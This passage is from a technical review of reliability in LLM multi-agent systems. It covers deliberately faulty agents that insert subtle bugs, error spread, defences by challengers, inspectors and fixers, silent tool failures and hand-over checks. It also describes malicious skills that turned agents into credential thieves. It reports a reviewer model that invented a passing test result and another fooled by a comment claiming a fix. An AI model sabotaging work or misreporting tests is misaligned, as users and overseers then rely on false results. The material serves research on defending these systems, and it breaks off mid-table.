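If all three agents make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time, which is no better than running one agent instead of three. If one of the three is always wrong and the other two err independently, the vote succeeds only when both of those are right. This happens 64% of the time, less often than a single sound agent is right. With five agents, one of them always wrong, the vote is right 82% of the time.

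Agents that share a model and a prompt are likely to make the same mistakes. If the request is ambiguous, all three drafters in the coding workflow may misread it the same way. Letting the agents talk to each other doesn't necessarily help. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out that communication links the agents' failures, and that debate does not consistently beat voting.

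### Six hand-built systems with one faulty agent

Huang's team tested two existing systems of each shape. People designed all six, so the study contains no automatically generated workflows.

- **Linear:** MetaGPT has five agents in the roles of a software company. Self-collaboration has an analyst, a coder and a tester.
- **Flat:** In Camel, a "user" agent and an "assistant" agent refine an answer together. SPP has one model play two to five personas.
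- **Hierarchical:** In MAD, two agents debate and a judge decides. AgentVerse recruits a team of experts for the problem and has a critic check their solution.

The tasks were programming (HumanEval), arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translation from Chinese, and judging which of two chatbot answers is better. Self-collaboration and SPP were tested only on programming. Every agent ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o at temperature zero. One agent at a time was faulty, and the others were not told.

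Huang and colleagues made agents faulty in two ways. The first, AutoTransform, uses a model to rewrite the agent's profile so that the agent appears to do its job but makes errors that are hard to notice. The second, AutoInject, leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages before they reach the other agents. It selects each message with probability $P_m$ and has GPT-3.5 rewrite a share $P_e$ of its lines or sentences so that they are wrong. By default, it alters a fifth of the lines in every message.

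Only the second method controls the amount of error. When the team rewrote an agent's profile to ask for syntax errors in 20% of its lines, an average of 1.6% of the lines had them. When they asked for 40%, the average was 9.5%, and individual results ranged from 0% to 90%.

The scores below run from 0 to 100 and average over the tasks.

| Condition | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
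| GPT-3.5, no fault | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Profile rewritten | 38.2 | 43.9 | 46.6 |
| Errors inserted | 38.3 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o, no fault | 67.2 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Profile rewritten | 30.1 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| Errors inserted | 44.1 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
| Average drop | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

The paper reports the drops as percentages, but they are points on the 0–100 scale. The largest drop, 37 points, came from linear systems in which GPT-4o followed a rewritten profile. GPT-4o follows instructions better than GPT-3.5 does, including instructions to make mistakes.

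Programming scores fell most, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for judging answers and 4.7 for translation. One wrong line can make a program fail its tests, whereas a translation with one poor phrase still gets most of its score. Using several agents reduced the loss, as inserted errors cut a single GPT-3.5 agent's programming score from 58.4 to 15.2, while the average for the six multi-agent systems fell from 64.7 to 39.2.

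### How many errors, and of what kind

In programming tests with GPT-3.5, Huang's team varied the share of messages that contained errors and the share of lines that were wrong in each of those messages. With errors in a fifth of the messages and a fifth of their lines, the average score was 60.6. Doubling either share lowered the score to about 53. Tripling the share of messages with errors lowered it further, to 47.5, but tripling the share of wrong lines left it at 53.8. The team suggests that when a message is full of errors, another agent notices and asks for a correction.

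The type of error also mattered. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems each system solved when every message from the faulty agent contained errors.

| System | Shape | No fault | Wrong logic inserted | Broken syntax inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
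| MAD | Hierarchical | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 |

Wrong logic did more damage than broken syntax on average, but two-thirds of the difference comes from Self-collaboration, which catches nearly all broken syntax by running its code through an external compiler. SPP and AgentVerse did worse with broken syntax than with wrong logic.

MAD solved more problems with broken syntax than without any fault. This was one of several such gains, the largest of which was 12.1%, for MAD with GPT-3.5 on judging chatbot answers. Huang and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that an obvious error can prompt agents to recheck the work and find an older mistake too. In one Camel run, the program for Fibonacci numbers already returned a wrong first value when AutoInject added another wrong line nearby. The "user" agent complained only about the new line,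 but the "assistant" fixed both errors. The second explanation is that an error can restart a debate in which agents built on the same model keep repeating themselves. Some of the gains may be due to chance, since the judging task has only 80 items.

Agents can also trust a claim about the code more than the code itself. In another example, the reviewing agent noticed a bug, received the same faulty line with a comment saying the bug had been corrected, and approved the code.

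### Shape or role?

The programming results complicate the ranking of shapes. With wrong logic inserted, the two flat systems lost 32 points on average, slightly more than the 29 lost by the two linear ones. Hierarchical AgentVerse and linear MetaGPT each lost 23.2 points. With broken syntax, having a compiler made more difference than having a leader, as linear Self-collaboration lost almost nothing and hierarchical AgentVerse lost 29 points.

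Huang's team acknowledges that each system kept its own code and role descriptions, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of shape from that of prompts. The faulty agent's role also differed between systems. In both linear systems it was the coder, whose work every later step depends on. In MAD it was one of two debaters, and the judge could side with the other. The hierarchical systems may have done well because the faulty agent was easier to replace.

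Faults in agents higher up the hierarchy do more harm. In MetaGPT, the programming score was 22.0 after the product manager's profile was rewritten and 26.8 after the coder's was. In AgentVerse, inserting errors into the solver's messages cut arithmetic accuracy from 28% to 20%. Adding errors to the critic's messages as well cut it to 14%, and adding them to the planner's instead cut it to 12%, a difference of one question out of 50.

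Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found that position had a much larger effect. They planted one false statement, an outdated notice about a data source, and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In two systems with a supervisor at the centre, the statement reached every agent when it started with the supervisor. When it started with a worker, whose errors the supervisor can filter, it reached only 9.7% of agents in one system and 15.9% in the other.

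Xie's team models the spread with a formula much like the one for chains. If an agent receives a false statement from $k$ others, and each has probability $\beta$ of getting it to adopt the statement, the agent adopts it with probability $1-(1-\beta)^k$. For systems in which every agent communicates with every other, the fitted $\beta$ was 0.37, so receiving the statement from three agents gives a 75% chance of adopting it. This treats the three as independent, even if they all got the statement from the same source. The statement eventually reached every agent in five of the six systems the team traced, including some with a reviewer. These figures describe the spread during execution, and a system can adopt a false statement and still give a correct final answer.

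A small experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the graph's shape. They built two systems of four GPT-3.5 agents, one with a leader and three workers and one in which all four talk to each other. On the 50 arithmetic questions, accuracy with a leader fell from 36% to 30% with a rewritten profile and to 28% with inserted errors. Without a leader, it fell from 28% to 20% and 16%, respectively. The system with a leader lost less accuracy, but the difference was only one or two questions.

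Hierarchical systems also remained the most robust with the other models tested. With Llama-3.1-70B and inserted errors, they lost 20.5 points, while linear systems lost 35.1 and flat ones 40.2. The advantage of hierarchy therefore looks better supported than the order of the other two. The study did not test whether these results hold for workflows that a model writes. An experimenter could check by inserting the same errors into AFlow's or ScoreFlow's workflows, which often mix the shapes.

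### Challengers and inspectors

Different graph shapes also seem to need different checks. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) compares annotated failures across systems and finds that layered pipelines tend to lose facts as information passes down the layers, while in centralised systems the leader's checks gradually stop matching what the workers are doing.

Huang's team tested two general remedies on Self-collaboration and Camel. The Challenger adds an instruction to each agent's profile, telling the agent to judge whether the message it just received contains deliberate errors. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message and rewrites the ones it finds faulty. The table gives Self-collaboration's programming scores.

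| Condition | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Profile rewritten | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The abstract says that the remedies recover "up to 96.4%" of the errors made by faulty agents. This figure describes one case: Self-collaboration, on programming, with a rewritten profile and both remedies. It is the share of the lost score that came back:

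$$\frac{75.0-43.3}{76.2-43.3}=0.964$$

For inserted errors, the same calculation gives 93%. Neither figure is the share of individual errors that the agents found and corrected.

The remedies also give the agents new information. The Challenger's instruction states that a saboteur is taking part, and the Inspector's states that there may be one. Such a warning can have a large effect by itself. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* (Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues, 2026), a leader calculated the pressure loss in a pipe with an adviser who recommended a wrong formula, both of them GPT-4o mini. Without a warning, the leader accepted the wrong formula in every run. With a warning about misleading advice, it rejected the formula in 47% of runs, and dropping the instruction to be concise raised this to as much as 87%. The leader was in charge in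 all of these runs, so the wording of the prompt mattered more here than the hierarchy.

Giving Self-collaboration's agents the warning without the request to check messages would show how much each contributes to the recovery. The remedies did little harm when no agent was faulty, so a mistaken warning seems to lower accuracy only slightly. The Inspector adds computation, though, because it needs a model call for every message.

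### Do unchecked agents multiply errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and coordination pattern. Its six benchmarks range from web research to software repair. The paper compares a single agent with four multi-agent patterns. Independent agents work alone, and a last step joins their outputs. Decentralised agents debate, centralised agents report to an orchestrator, and the hybrid pattern combines an orchestrator with some direct exchange between agents.

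| Pattern | Tasks solved (%) | Extra turns (%) | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0 | 58 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7 | 263 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3 | 285 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2 | 515 | 5.1 |

The 17.2 figure estimates, from the tokens in execution traces, how much extra work arises when coordination fails. It can't be a ratio of failure rates, because single agents already fail on 53.4% of tasks and no system could fail even twice as often. Measured by failed tasks, the table implies an amplification of 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for centralised ones. Kim and colleagues put the task-level figures at roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

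*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a theoretical limit that shows a similar pattern. It considers $n$ agents that each handle part of a task and fail independently with probability $p$. The whole task fails with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which is at most $np$, so splitting the work can multiply the failure rate by at most $n$. A leader that catches some of the errors lowers this limit. The paper cites the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 next to its theorem, but they measure something different. With four agents, the theorem allows a factor of at most 4.

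Kim's team also tested whether amplification predicts success after controlling for other properties of the system, and found no significant effect ($p=0.658$). The test is weak because each pattern has the same amplification value for all models and benchmarks, so the data contain only five different values.

This experiment measures ordinary mistakes, since nobody inserted faults. It also provides little evidence about voting, because the last step in the independent pattern joins the outputs without comparing them. That pattern's low score fits what Cadet and colleagues found for isolated parallel solvers. But the value of a leader depended heavily on the task. Centralised systems scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can research different questions in parallel, but 50% lower on planning in Minecraft, where each action depends on the previous one.

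### Larger models in a linear workflow

In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) asked whether chains are fragile by nature or only when no agent can correct the work. They simplified MetaGPT to a strict chain and instructed the engineer agent to put subtle bugs in its code. In one version, a reviewer writes a report but no agent acts on it. In the other, a "fixer" rewrites the code if the reviewer finds a problem. All agents in a run share the same model. The figures are percentages of HumanEval problems solved with Qwen 3.5 in five sizes, measured in billions of parameters.

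| Size | Honest engineer, no fixer | Saboteur, no fixer | Saboteur and fixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| 2 | 61.6 | 59.1 | 61.6 |
| 4 | 84.1 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| 9 | 91.5 | 70.7 | 92.1 |
| 27 | 97.6 | 43.9 | 97.0 |

Without a fixer, sabotage lowered the largest model's score by 53.7 points. With one, the score was 0.6 points lower than with an honest engineer. Larger models were better at both carrying out the harmful instruction and undoing its effects. The smallest model lost nothing, partly because it solved so few problems. But the 4-billion-parameter model solved 84% of the problems and lost only 2.4 points, apparently because it wrote correct code despite the instruction to add bugs.

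Gemma 3, the other model family, shows the same pattern less neatly. Without a fixer, the loss was 27.4 points at 12 billion parameters and 23.8 at 27 billion. With a fixer, the losses shrank to 4.9 and 2.4 points respectively.

McAllister and colleagues conclude that the weakness attributed to linear systems may come from a lack of correction. This is convincing for their own chain, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier results. Both of Huang's linear systems ended with a tester. Self-collaboration's compiler clearly led to corrections, but the system still lost 35 points to wrong logic. A chain with a tester is still vulnerable to the kinds of error the tester misses.

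The fixer has similar gaps. Among models of 9 billion parameters or more, correction failed to undo the sabotage in 19 cases. The reviewer missed the bug in seven, and in eleven it reported a problem but the repaired code still failed. The reviewer read the code without running it, and in one case it invented a successful test result for an input on which the program fails, a bug that running the tests would have caught.

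The remaining case came from a mistake in the orchestration code, which skipped the fixer if "NO_ISSUES" appeared anywhere in the review. The reviewer had correctly described the bug but also advised checking the new code until it reached "NO_ISSUES", so the program returned the faulty code. This was the only problem on which the largest Qwen model lost to the saboteur.

HumanEval problems are short, and a fixer may find it much harder to spot a subtle bug in a large codebase. The experiment also includes no model above 27 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether correction keeps pace with sabotage in the strongest current models.

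### A second route for the same information

Another experiment seems to contradict Huang's ranking. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or corrupted messages between agents working on 100 tasks, such as online shopping and software repair. Their "flat" system succeeded in 53.0% of the affected runs, the sequential one in 3.3% and the hierarchical one in 3.2%.

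"Flat" and "hierarchical" have different meanings here. The flat system is a chain with one extra arrow that carries the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent. The hierarchical system's supervisor has only one worker, so it has no second answer to compare, whereas the judge in MAD receives arguments from two debaters.

The extra arrow helped only with faults that came after the two routes split. When the message carrying the worker's evidence was lost, the arrow raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points. When the fault hit an earlier message, the difference was under one point, because both routes depended on the same missing information. Changing the model recovered at most 4.5% of the failed runs, while adding the second route recovered 19% to 27%.

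In a follow-up, Zhou and colleagues added a check that rejects faulty evidence and requests it again. When corruption affected only the first delivery, the check raised the chain's successes from 0 to 18 in 18 runs. When corruption also affected the repeat delivery, the chain failed every time, but the system with two routes still succeeded in all 18 runs. When corruption affected both routes, neither system succeeded in any run, with or without the check.

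## Corrupted files and failing tools during execution

Bad information can also enter a workflow from outside, when a parser misreads a spreadsheet or a tool returns a wrong number. The answer can then be wrong even if every agent does its job properly. The experiments on faulty agents mostly altered the messages between agents. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) instead corrupted file contents and compared the execution trace and the answer with those of a clean run.

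### Comparing a clean run with a corrupted one

The 32 tasks come from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for assistant agents, and each has at least one attached file (a table, document, image or sound recording). People designed the orchestration, which stayed fixed throughout. A coordinator picks which specialist works next, and the specialists read from and write to a shared workspace. Some specialists handle one type of file, while others run calculations, check facts or write the final answer.

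In the corrupted run of each pair, a program altered the parser's output, not the file itself, because misreadings are more common than damaged files. In tables, it swapped columns, duplicated rows, changed units or put symbols into number cells. In documents, it imitated scanning errors or removed sections. It blurred images or added watermarks to them, and added noise to recordings. The team ran 614 pairs with three models: GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B.

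Two runs rarely use the same words, so Mazhar and colleagues reduce each logged event to a signature that keeps only what matters for the course of the run. For a routing decision, the signature records which agent the coordinator chose. For a tool call, it records the tool, the operation and whether the call succeeded. If $S(\tau)$ is the list of signatures from the clean run and $S(\tilde\tau)$ the list from the corrupted one, the distance between the traces is

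$$d_{\text{norm}}(\tau,\tilde\tau)=\frac{\text{ED}\big(S(\tau),S(\tilde\tau)\big)}{\max\big(|S(\tau)|,|S(\tilde\tau)|\big)}$$

where ED, the edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. The result is 0 for identical traces and 1 for traces with nothing in common. The first divergence point $t^*$ is the first position at which the aligned lists differ.

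The paper's illustration starts from the question of which division had the highest revenue growth. A parser misreads merged header cells, so the next steps use the wrong columns and calculate impossible growth figures. The planner then tries other readings of the table, parses it again and cross-checks the results, and the run grows from three steps to nine. Traces like these would fit the description:

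```
clean:      parse > calculate > answer

corrupted:  parse > reinterpret > parse > validate > parse
            > cross-check > calculate > validate > answer
```

The corrupted trace contains all three clean events in their original order, plus six new ones. The edit distance is therefore 6, and the normalised distance is 6/9, or 0.67. It would have been 1 if none of the clean events had appeared in the corrupted trace. The traces first differ at the second event.

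A real run grew by the same amount, from three steps to nine, after the program put symbols into the number cells of a spreadsheet. The longer workflow included repeated Python calculations and rounds of fact-checking, and it gave the same answer as the clean run.

To measure ordinary variation, Mazhar and colleagues ran 20 of the tasks five times each without corruption. The median distance between the traces of two clean runs was 0, and the mean was 0.05. At least a quarter of the pairs differed by about 0.12 or more, so a small distance in a corrupted run is weak evidence that the corruption caused the difference. This control covers only the traces. Some answers would probably have changed between clean runs too, and readers cannot subtract those changes using the published figures.

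### When the trace changes and the answer doesn't

The table gives the share of corrupted runs with each outcome.

| | Same answer as the clean run | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace unchanged** | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| **Trace changed** | 40.3% | 39.9% |

Mazhar and colleagues say their main analysis covers GPT-5-mini, but they describe these shares as covering all corrupted runs. GPT-5-mini changed its trace and kept its answer in 48.6% of runs, Qwen in 38.3% and Llama in 35.4%. The average is 40.8%, close to the 40.3% in the table, so the table pools all three models' runs.

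The 15.3% are the silent errors. In one case, the program put a watermark on an image. Both runs went from the planner to the image specialist to the agent that writes the answer and made identical tool calls, but the corrupted run left some fractions out of its list.

Mazhar and colleagues conclude that trace changes and answer changes are "decoupled", but their figures suggest a negative association. Half of the runs with a changed trace gave a different answer, compared with 77% of the runs with an unchanged trace. A changed trace may mean that the workflow reacted to the corruption instead of carrying on as before. The mix of files could also explain the pattern, because some kinds of corruption may alter answers without giving the coordinator any reason to pick a different agent.

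This study counts a workflow as having recovered if it gives the same answer as the clean run, even if that answer was wrong and the workflow took a long detour to reach it. A workflow that corrects a mistake from the clean run therefore counts as corrupted.

### Detours, early stops and their cost

Among the runs with a changed trace, 80.6% used different agents or tools or a different order, 37.4% ran longer and 25.3% stopped early, with some runs counted in more than one group. Early stopping was typical of runs with sound recordings, where a failed transcription left the later agents with nothing to process.

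The first divergence point helps locate the problem. Misaligned columns or garbled characters tend to change the trace within its first tenth, because the agents can't read the data properly. A slightly wrong number can pass through extraction unnoticed and change the trace only when an agent uses it in a calculation.

| Outcome | Median tokens relative to the clean run |
|---|---|
| Trace unchanged, answer different | 1.0 |
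| Trace changed, answer the same | 1.5 |
| Both changed, run stopped early | 0.71 |
| Both changed, run took longer | 2.1 |

A spending limit would not catch the typical silent error, because a run with one costs no more than a clean run. It would also stop some runs that would have reached the original answer, since a quarter of those that took a detour and still reached it used at least 2.5 times the usual number of tokens. With GPT-5-mini, watermarks roughly doubled the cost, yet only 7% of those runs matched the clean answer. Runs with garbled characters cost slightly more, and 23.3% of them matched.

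Mazhar and colleagues also report that only 16.3% of runs costing more than twice the baseline gave correct answers, and that 76.2% of runs costing less than 1.2 times the baseline gave incorrect ones. "Correct" here probably means matching GAIA's reference answer, not the clean run's answer. The outcome table shows that 44.8% of answers stayed the same as in the clean run, so if "correct" meant unchanged, runs costing 1.2 to 2 times the baseline would have to do far better than both the cheaper and the more expensive ones. If "correct" does mean matching GAIA's answer, many clean runs were probably wrong too, and some of the recoveries only reproduced a wrong answer.

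### Visible and silent tool failures

Agent frameworks usually come with guardrails that check for crashed tools, repeated retries, low confidence and excessive cost. These guardrails can miss a misread table, because the tool call produces no error message and counts as a success, no agent retries it and the cost stays normal. They may also flag a detour that would have ended in the right answer.

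Tools can also fail visibly or silently. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists timeouts, partial responses and changed data formats among the faults that occur in production but not in controlled benchmarks. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, compared visible faults with silent ones. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools, and a program makes a chosen tool fail at a chosen point. A visible fault returns an error such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable", while a silent one returns a well-formed but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either kind of fault can affect only the first call to the tool or every call.

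An agent recovers if it retries after a temporary fault, finds another route after a permanent one, or stops and reports the problem when no route exists. The table gives average recovery rates for nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, when the prompt warned that tools might fail. The rates for silent faults are calculated from the gaps that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Fault affects | Visible fault | Silent fault |
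|---|---|---|
| First call only | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Every call | 38.1% | 17.6% |

The top row matters most because calling the tool again would have fixed either fault. The agents usually did so after an error message but seldom after a wrong result. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when all tools worked but fewer than 6% after a temporary silent fault. With the warning, it completed 28% after such a fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved more, from 7% to 43%, but remained well below its 71% with working tools.

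Larger models were not much better at recovering. Across six open models from several developers, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points on tasks with working tools but only 4.9 points in recovery. These estimates are rough because they come from so few models and the models have different developers.

Ordinary code could catch many of ToolMaze's silent faults, such as impossible values, contradictory dates and missing fields. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) uses errors that look plausible. In one example, an agent asks which store had the highest revenue. The correct result is Store B with $450,000, but a program between the tool and the agent changes it to Store A with $450,000. The source table stays intact, so the agent could find the mistake by checking the rows.

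In 118 data-analysis tasks, such errors lowered a GPT model's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the agent framework. With correct tool results, the model had solved 92% to 99% of the tasks. A rule that revenue must lie within a normal range wouldn't help here, because the amount is correct and only the store is wrong.

Rerunning the task from scratch helped more than asking a second run to check the first answer. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a single run solved 89% of the tasks despite the errors. Starting again from scratch and keeping the second answer raised this to 100%, but took about twice as long. Giving the second run the first answer with instructions to verify it reached only 90%, perhaps because the first answer biased the second run. Adding a checklist to those instructions raised this to 97%.

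However, the program corrupted only one tool result per task, so the second run could get clean data. Tao and Yin therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they controlled the data the second attempt saw. With clean data, all 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews of the first attempt succeeded. With corrupted data, none did. A second attempt or review helps when it has better evidence, so a fact-checking agent gains nothing by rereading the same misparsed table. Similarly, the workflows whose messages Zhou and colleagues corrupted recovered through a second route.

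### Checking data at the hand-over

The hand-over between two agents is a natural place for a check, because the data there has a known form and the next agent hasn't used it yet. In the revenue example, Mazhar and colleagues suggest that a rule on header alignment or plausible values would have rejected the table before the workflow took its detour. For a table of divisions and yearly revenue, such rules could look like this:

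```python
def check_table(table, stated_totals):
    assert list(table.columns) == ["division", "last_year", "this_year"]
    assert table["division"].is_unique
    for year in ["last_year", "this_year"]:
        assert (table[year] >= 0).all()
        assert abs(table[year].sum() - stated_totals[year]) < 1
```

The function checks the headers, looks for duplicate divisions and negative revenue, and compares each column with a total stated elsewhere in the report. Mazhar and colleagues did not test any such checks, but we can work out which of their corruptions these would catch.

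| Corruption | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Header labels mixed up | Caught by the list of expected columns |
| A row duplicated | Caught, because a division appears twice |
| Symbols in number cells | Caught, because the comparison or the sum fails |
| Values swapped between the two years | Caught only by the stated totals |
| Revenues swapped between two divisions | Missed, because every total stays the same |
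| Entries missing from a list read off an image | Missed, unless the expected number of entries is known |

The fifth row resembles the error with the two stores. Catching it requires going back to the source, for example by reading the file with a different parser and comparing the results. That takes more work than a simple rule but much less than six extra steps.

Developers often write weaker checks than these. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. For each place, one AI agent, without seeing the code, listed the conditions the call should meet, another listed those the code enforced, and human reviewers checked the work. Of these places, 82% had checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met all the expected conditions. The code relied more on cleaning up a malformed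 reply or trying again (479 cases) than on comparing the reply with a list of permitted values or a range (114 cases). Checks for malformed replies miss silent errors because those replies are well formed.

A check can also be too loose. STORM, a system that researches and writes articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or begin its reply with "No". The code blocks the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it treats a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer as approval.

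Strict checks carry the opposite risk. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) tested a rule-based system from Elina's own company that halts a workflow when a hand-over breaks a written contract. For example, if the contract permits a 10% discount and the pricing agent grants 40%, the invoicing agent never receives the data. The experiment covered 522 trials of six simulated business workflows, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5, with errors planted in the data.

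The rules halted 94 runs, and 35 of these halts were false alarms caused by defects in the rules. When Elina excluded halts that could not be traced to a real defect, the checked workflows scored 8% to 29% higher than the unchecked ones in five of the six workflows and about the same in the sixth. This exclusion favors the checked workflows because it drops runs that the rules wrongly halted. When those halts counted as failed work, the checked version scored lower in four of the six workflows. The largest drop was 61%, in hospital triage, where 16 of 22 halts had no verified cause.

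An earlier version of the paper reported gains in all six workflows because some of its scoring programs counted any early halt as a success. Elina found the mistake in an audit and withdrew the claim. However, in the workflow that turns sales leads into invoices, eight halts stopped arithmetic errors that nobody had planted. A team could get this benefit with less risk by first letting new rules log warnings on ordinary data, and allowing them to halt a run only after the false alarms have stopped.

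Hand-overs can also lose information. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build AI agents for given tasks. In one of the systems, an orchestrator delegates the programming to a sub-agent that knows only what the orchestrator writes in its request. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had a required detail but didn't pass it on. Most of these losses occurred in compliance-review tasks, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the rest 0.44. A list of required fields would have caught these omissions, but a rule about permitted values would not, because it only checks values that are present.

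### Flawed instructions and unreliable tools

In all of these experiments, the agents had sound instructions and poor data. *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) varied the instructions as well. Its 5,040 tasks are built from 30 simulated software tools that fail at random. By default, a call succeeds 80% of the time. Otherwise the tool returns one of five errors, such as a timeout or an invalid-input message. The agent has ten turns to finish each task.

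Each task comes with one of four prompts. The plainest gives only the essential information. The chain-of-thought prompt adds instructions to reason step by step. The near-optimal prompt contains a detailed plan from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. The program searches for the plan with the highest expected success given how often the tools fail. It rewards plans first for covering the right tools, then for using them in an efficient order. The last prompt contains a deliberately flawed plan.

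Ao and colleagues use seven kinds of flaw. The examples below are constructed for a task in which the agent must read a sales file, convert the amounts from dollars to euros and save a report.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong order | Save the report, then convert the amounts |
| Misused tool | Convert the amounts with a text translator |
| Wrong parameter | Convert from pounds instead of dollars |
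| Missing step | Skip the conversion |
| Redundant step | Read the file twice |
| Break in the logic | Convert a table that no earlier step produces |
| Drift in meaning | Gradually turn from reporting sales to describing the file |

A model reads these plans as text, so it may notice a missing step and fill it in, whereas a generated script would leave the step out every time. ResiliBench therefore shows how well models cope with a bad plan, and errors in the plan probably do less harm there than they would if the plan were run as code.

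Some flaws do harm by using up turns. Suppose a task needs eight successful calls, and the agent makes one call per turn, retrying any that fail. If each call succeeds independently with probability 0.8, the agent has a 68% chance of finishing in ten turns. If a redundant step uses up one turn, the chance falls to 44%. A task that needs only five successful calls leaves more turns to spare, and the agent has a 99% chance of finishing it in ten.

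The average success rates were 62.1% with near-optimal plans, 54.3% with flawed plans, 51.4% with the plain prompt and 50.8% with chain-of-thought prompting. On average, flawed plans did better than no plan and about 8 percentage points worse than near-optimal plans, but the results for individual models don't support this as a general rule.

| Model | Plain prompt | Near-optimal plan | Flawed plan |
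|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 67.7% | 62.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 54.3% | 60.1% | 20.0% |
| Average of seven models | 51.4% | 62.1% | 54.3% |

GPT-4o-mini lost only 5.5 points to flaws in the plan and still scored much higher than it did without a plan. Gemini-2.5-Flash lost 40 points and would have scored far higher with no plan. If the average for flawed plans covers the same seven models as the other averages, Gemini accounts for almost three-quarters of the gap between near-optimal and flawed plans. The other six models average 62.5% with a near-optimal plan and about 60% with a flawed one.

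The averages also pool all seven flaws, which aren't equally harmful. Ao and colleagues report that the more advanced models handled wrong orders and wrong parameters but were vulnerable to drift in meaning. A model can often repair a wrong parameter by comparing the plan with the task, but a plan whose meaning drifts may look coherent at every step.

The ranking also does not show that reasoning step by step is worse than following a bad plan. The flawed prompt is a detailed plan with some parts damaged, so it still contains a good deal of information about which tools to use and when. The chain-of-thought prompt contains none. Full success also requires using all the tools in the proper sequence, so a prompt that spells out the sequence has an advantage. A fairer test of reasoning would give the model the same flawed plan twice, once with and once without an instruction to look for mistakes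 before starting.

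## Deliberate tampering, and generators trained to resist it

In ResiliBench, researchers wrote the flawed plans, but a user may also receive a workflow that somebody has sabotaged. The risk grows when many people download workflows from one place. Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues (2026) propose such a place in *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store*, arguing that an agent that plans and acts within seconds gives its user an untested prototype. Their store would hold workflows that teams of AI agents have designed, tested and attacked before release. One workflow for booking a hotel that a friend recommended could then serve many users, who would share the cost of testing it. They warn that an attacker might get a harmful workflow into the store, or use a fake one to draw requests away from a trusted one.

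Public registries already exist for skills, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills in a collection of 98,380, and the platforms removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. *MalSkills* (2026) found 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that already screen for malicious skills. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a campaign in which attackers published harmless copies of real skills and changed them only after downloads had accumulated, so a check at upload would have found nothing wrong. One family of copies reached 1.7 million installs, though this figure counts downloads, not victims.

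### How much damage an altered workflow does

*Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks with Signed Trajectories* (Li, Chen and Li, 2026) measures what happens when agents follow altered workflows. In the paper's setting, agents upload execution traces, a cloud service condenses the traces into workflows, and other agents download the workflows. The attacker can change anything in the repository and controls a minority of the contributing agents.

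The experiment tested the effect of deleting, inserting, substituting and reordering steps. Three small models (LongChat-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) followed the workflows on mathematics (MathQA and MATH), programming (MBPP), fact-checking (FEVER) and a mixture of all four datasets. WorkflowPerturb only scored its edited workflows, whereas this team also ran theirs. The agents solved about 62% of the tasks on average with the original workflows and 16.83% with the edited ones.

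The table averages the detailed results over all models and benchmarks. The last column gives the share of previously solved tasks that the agents no longer solved.

| Edit | Accuracy afterwards (%) | Solved tasks lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
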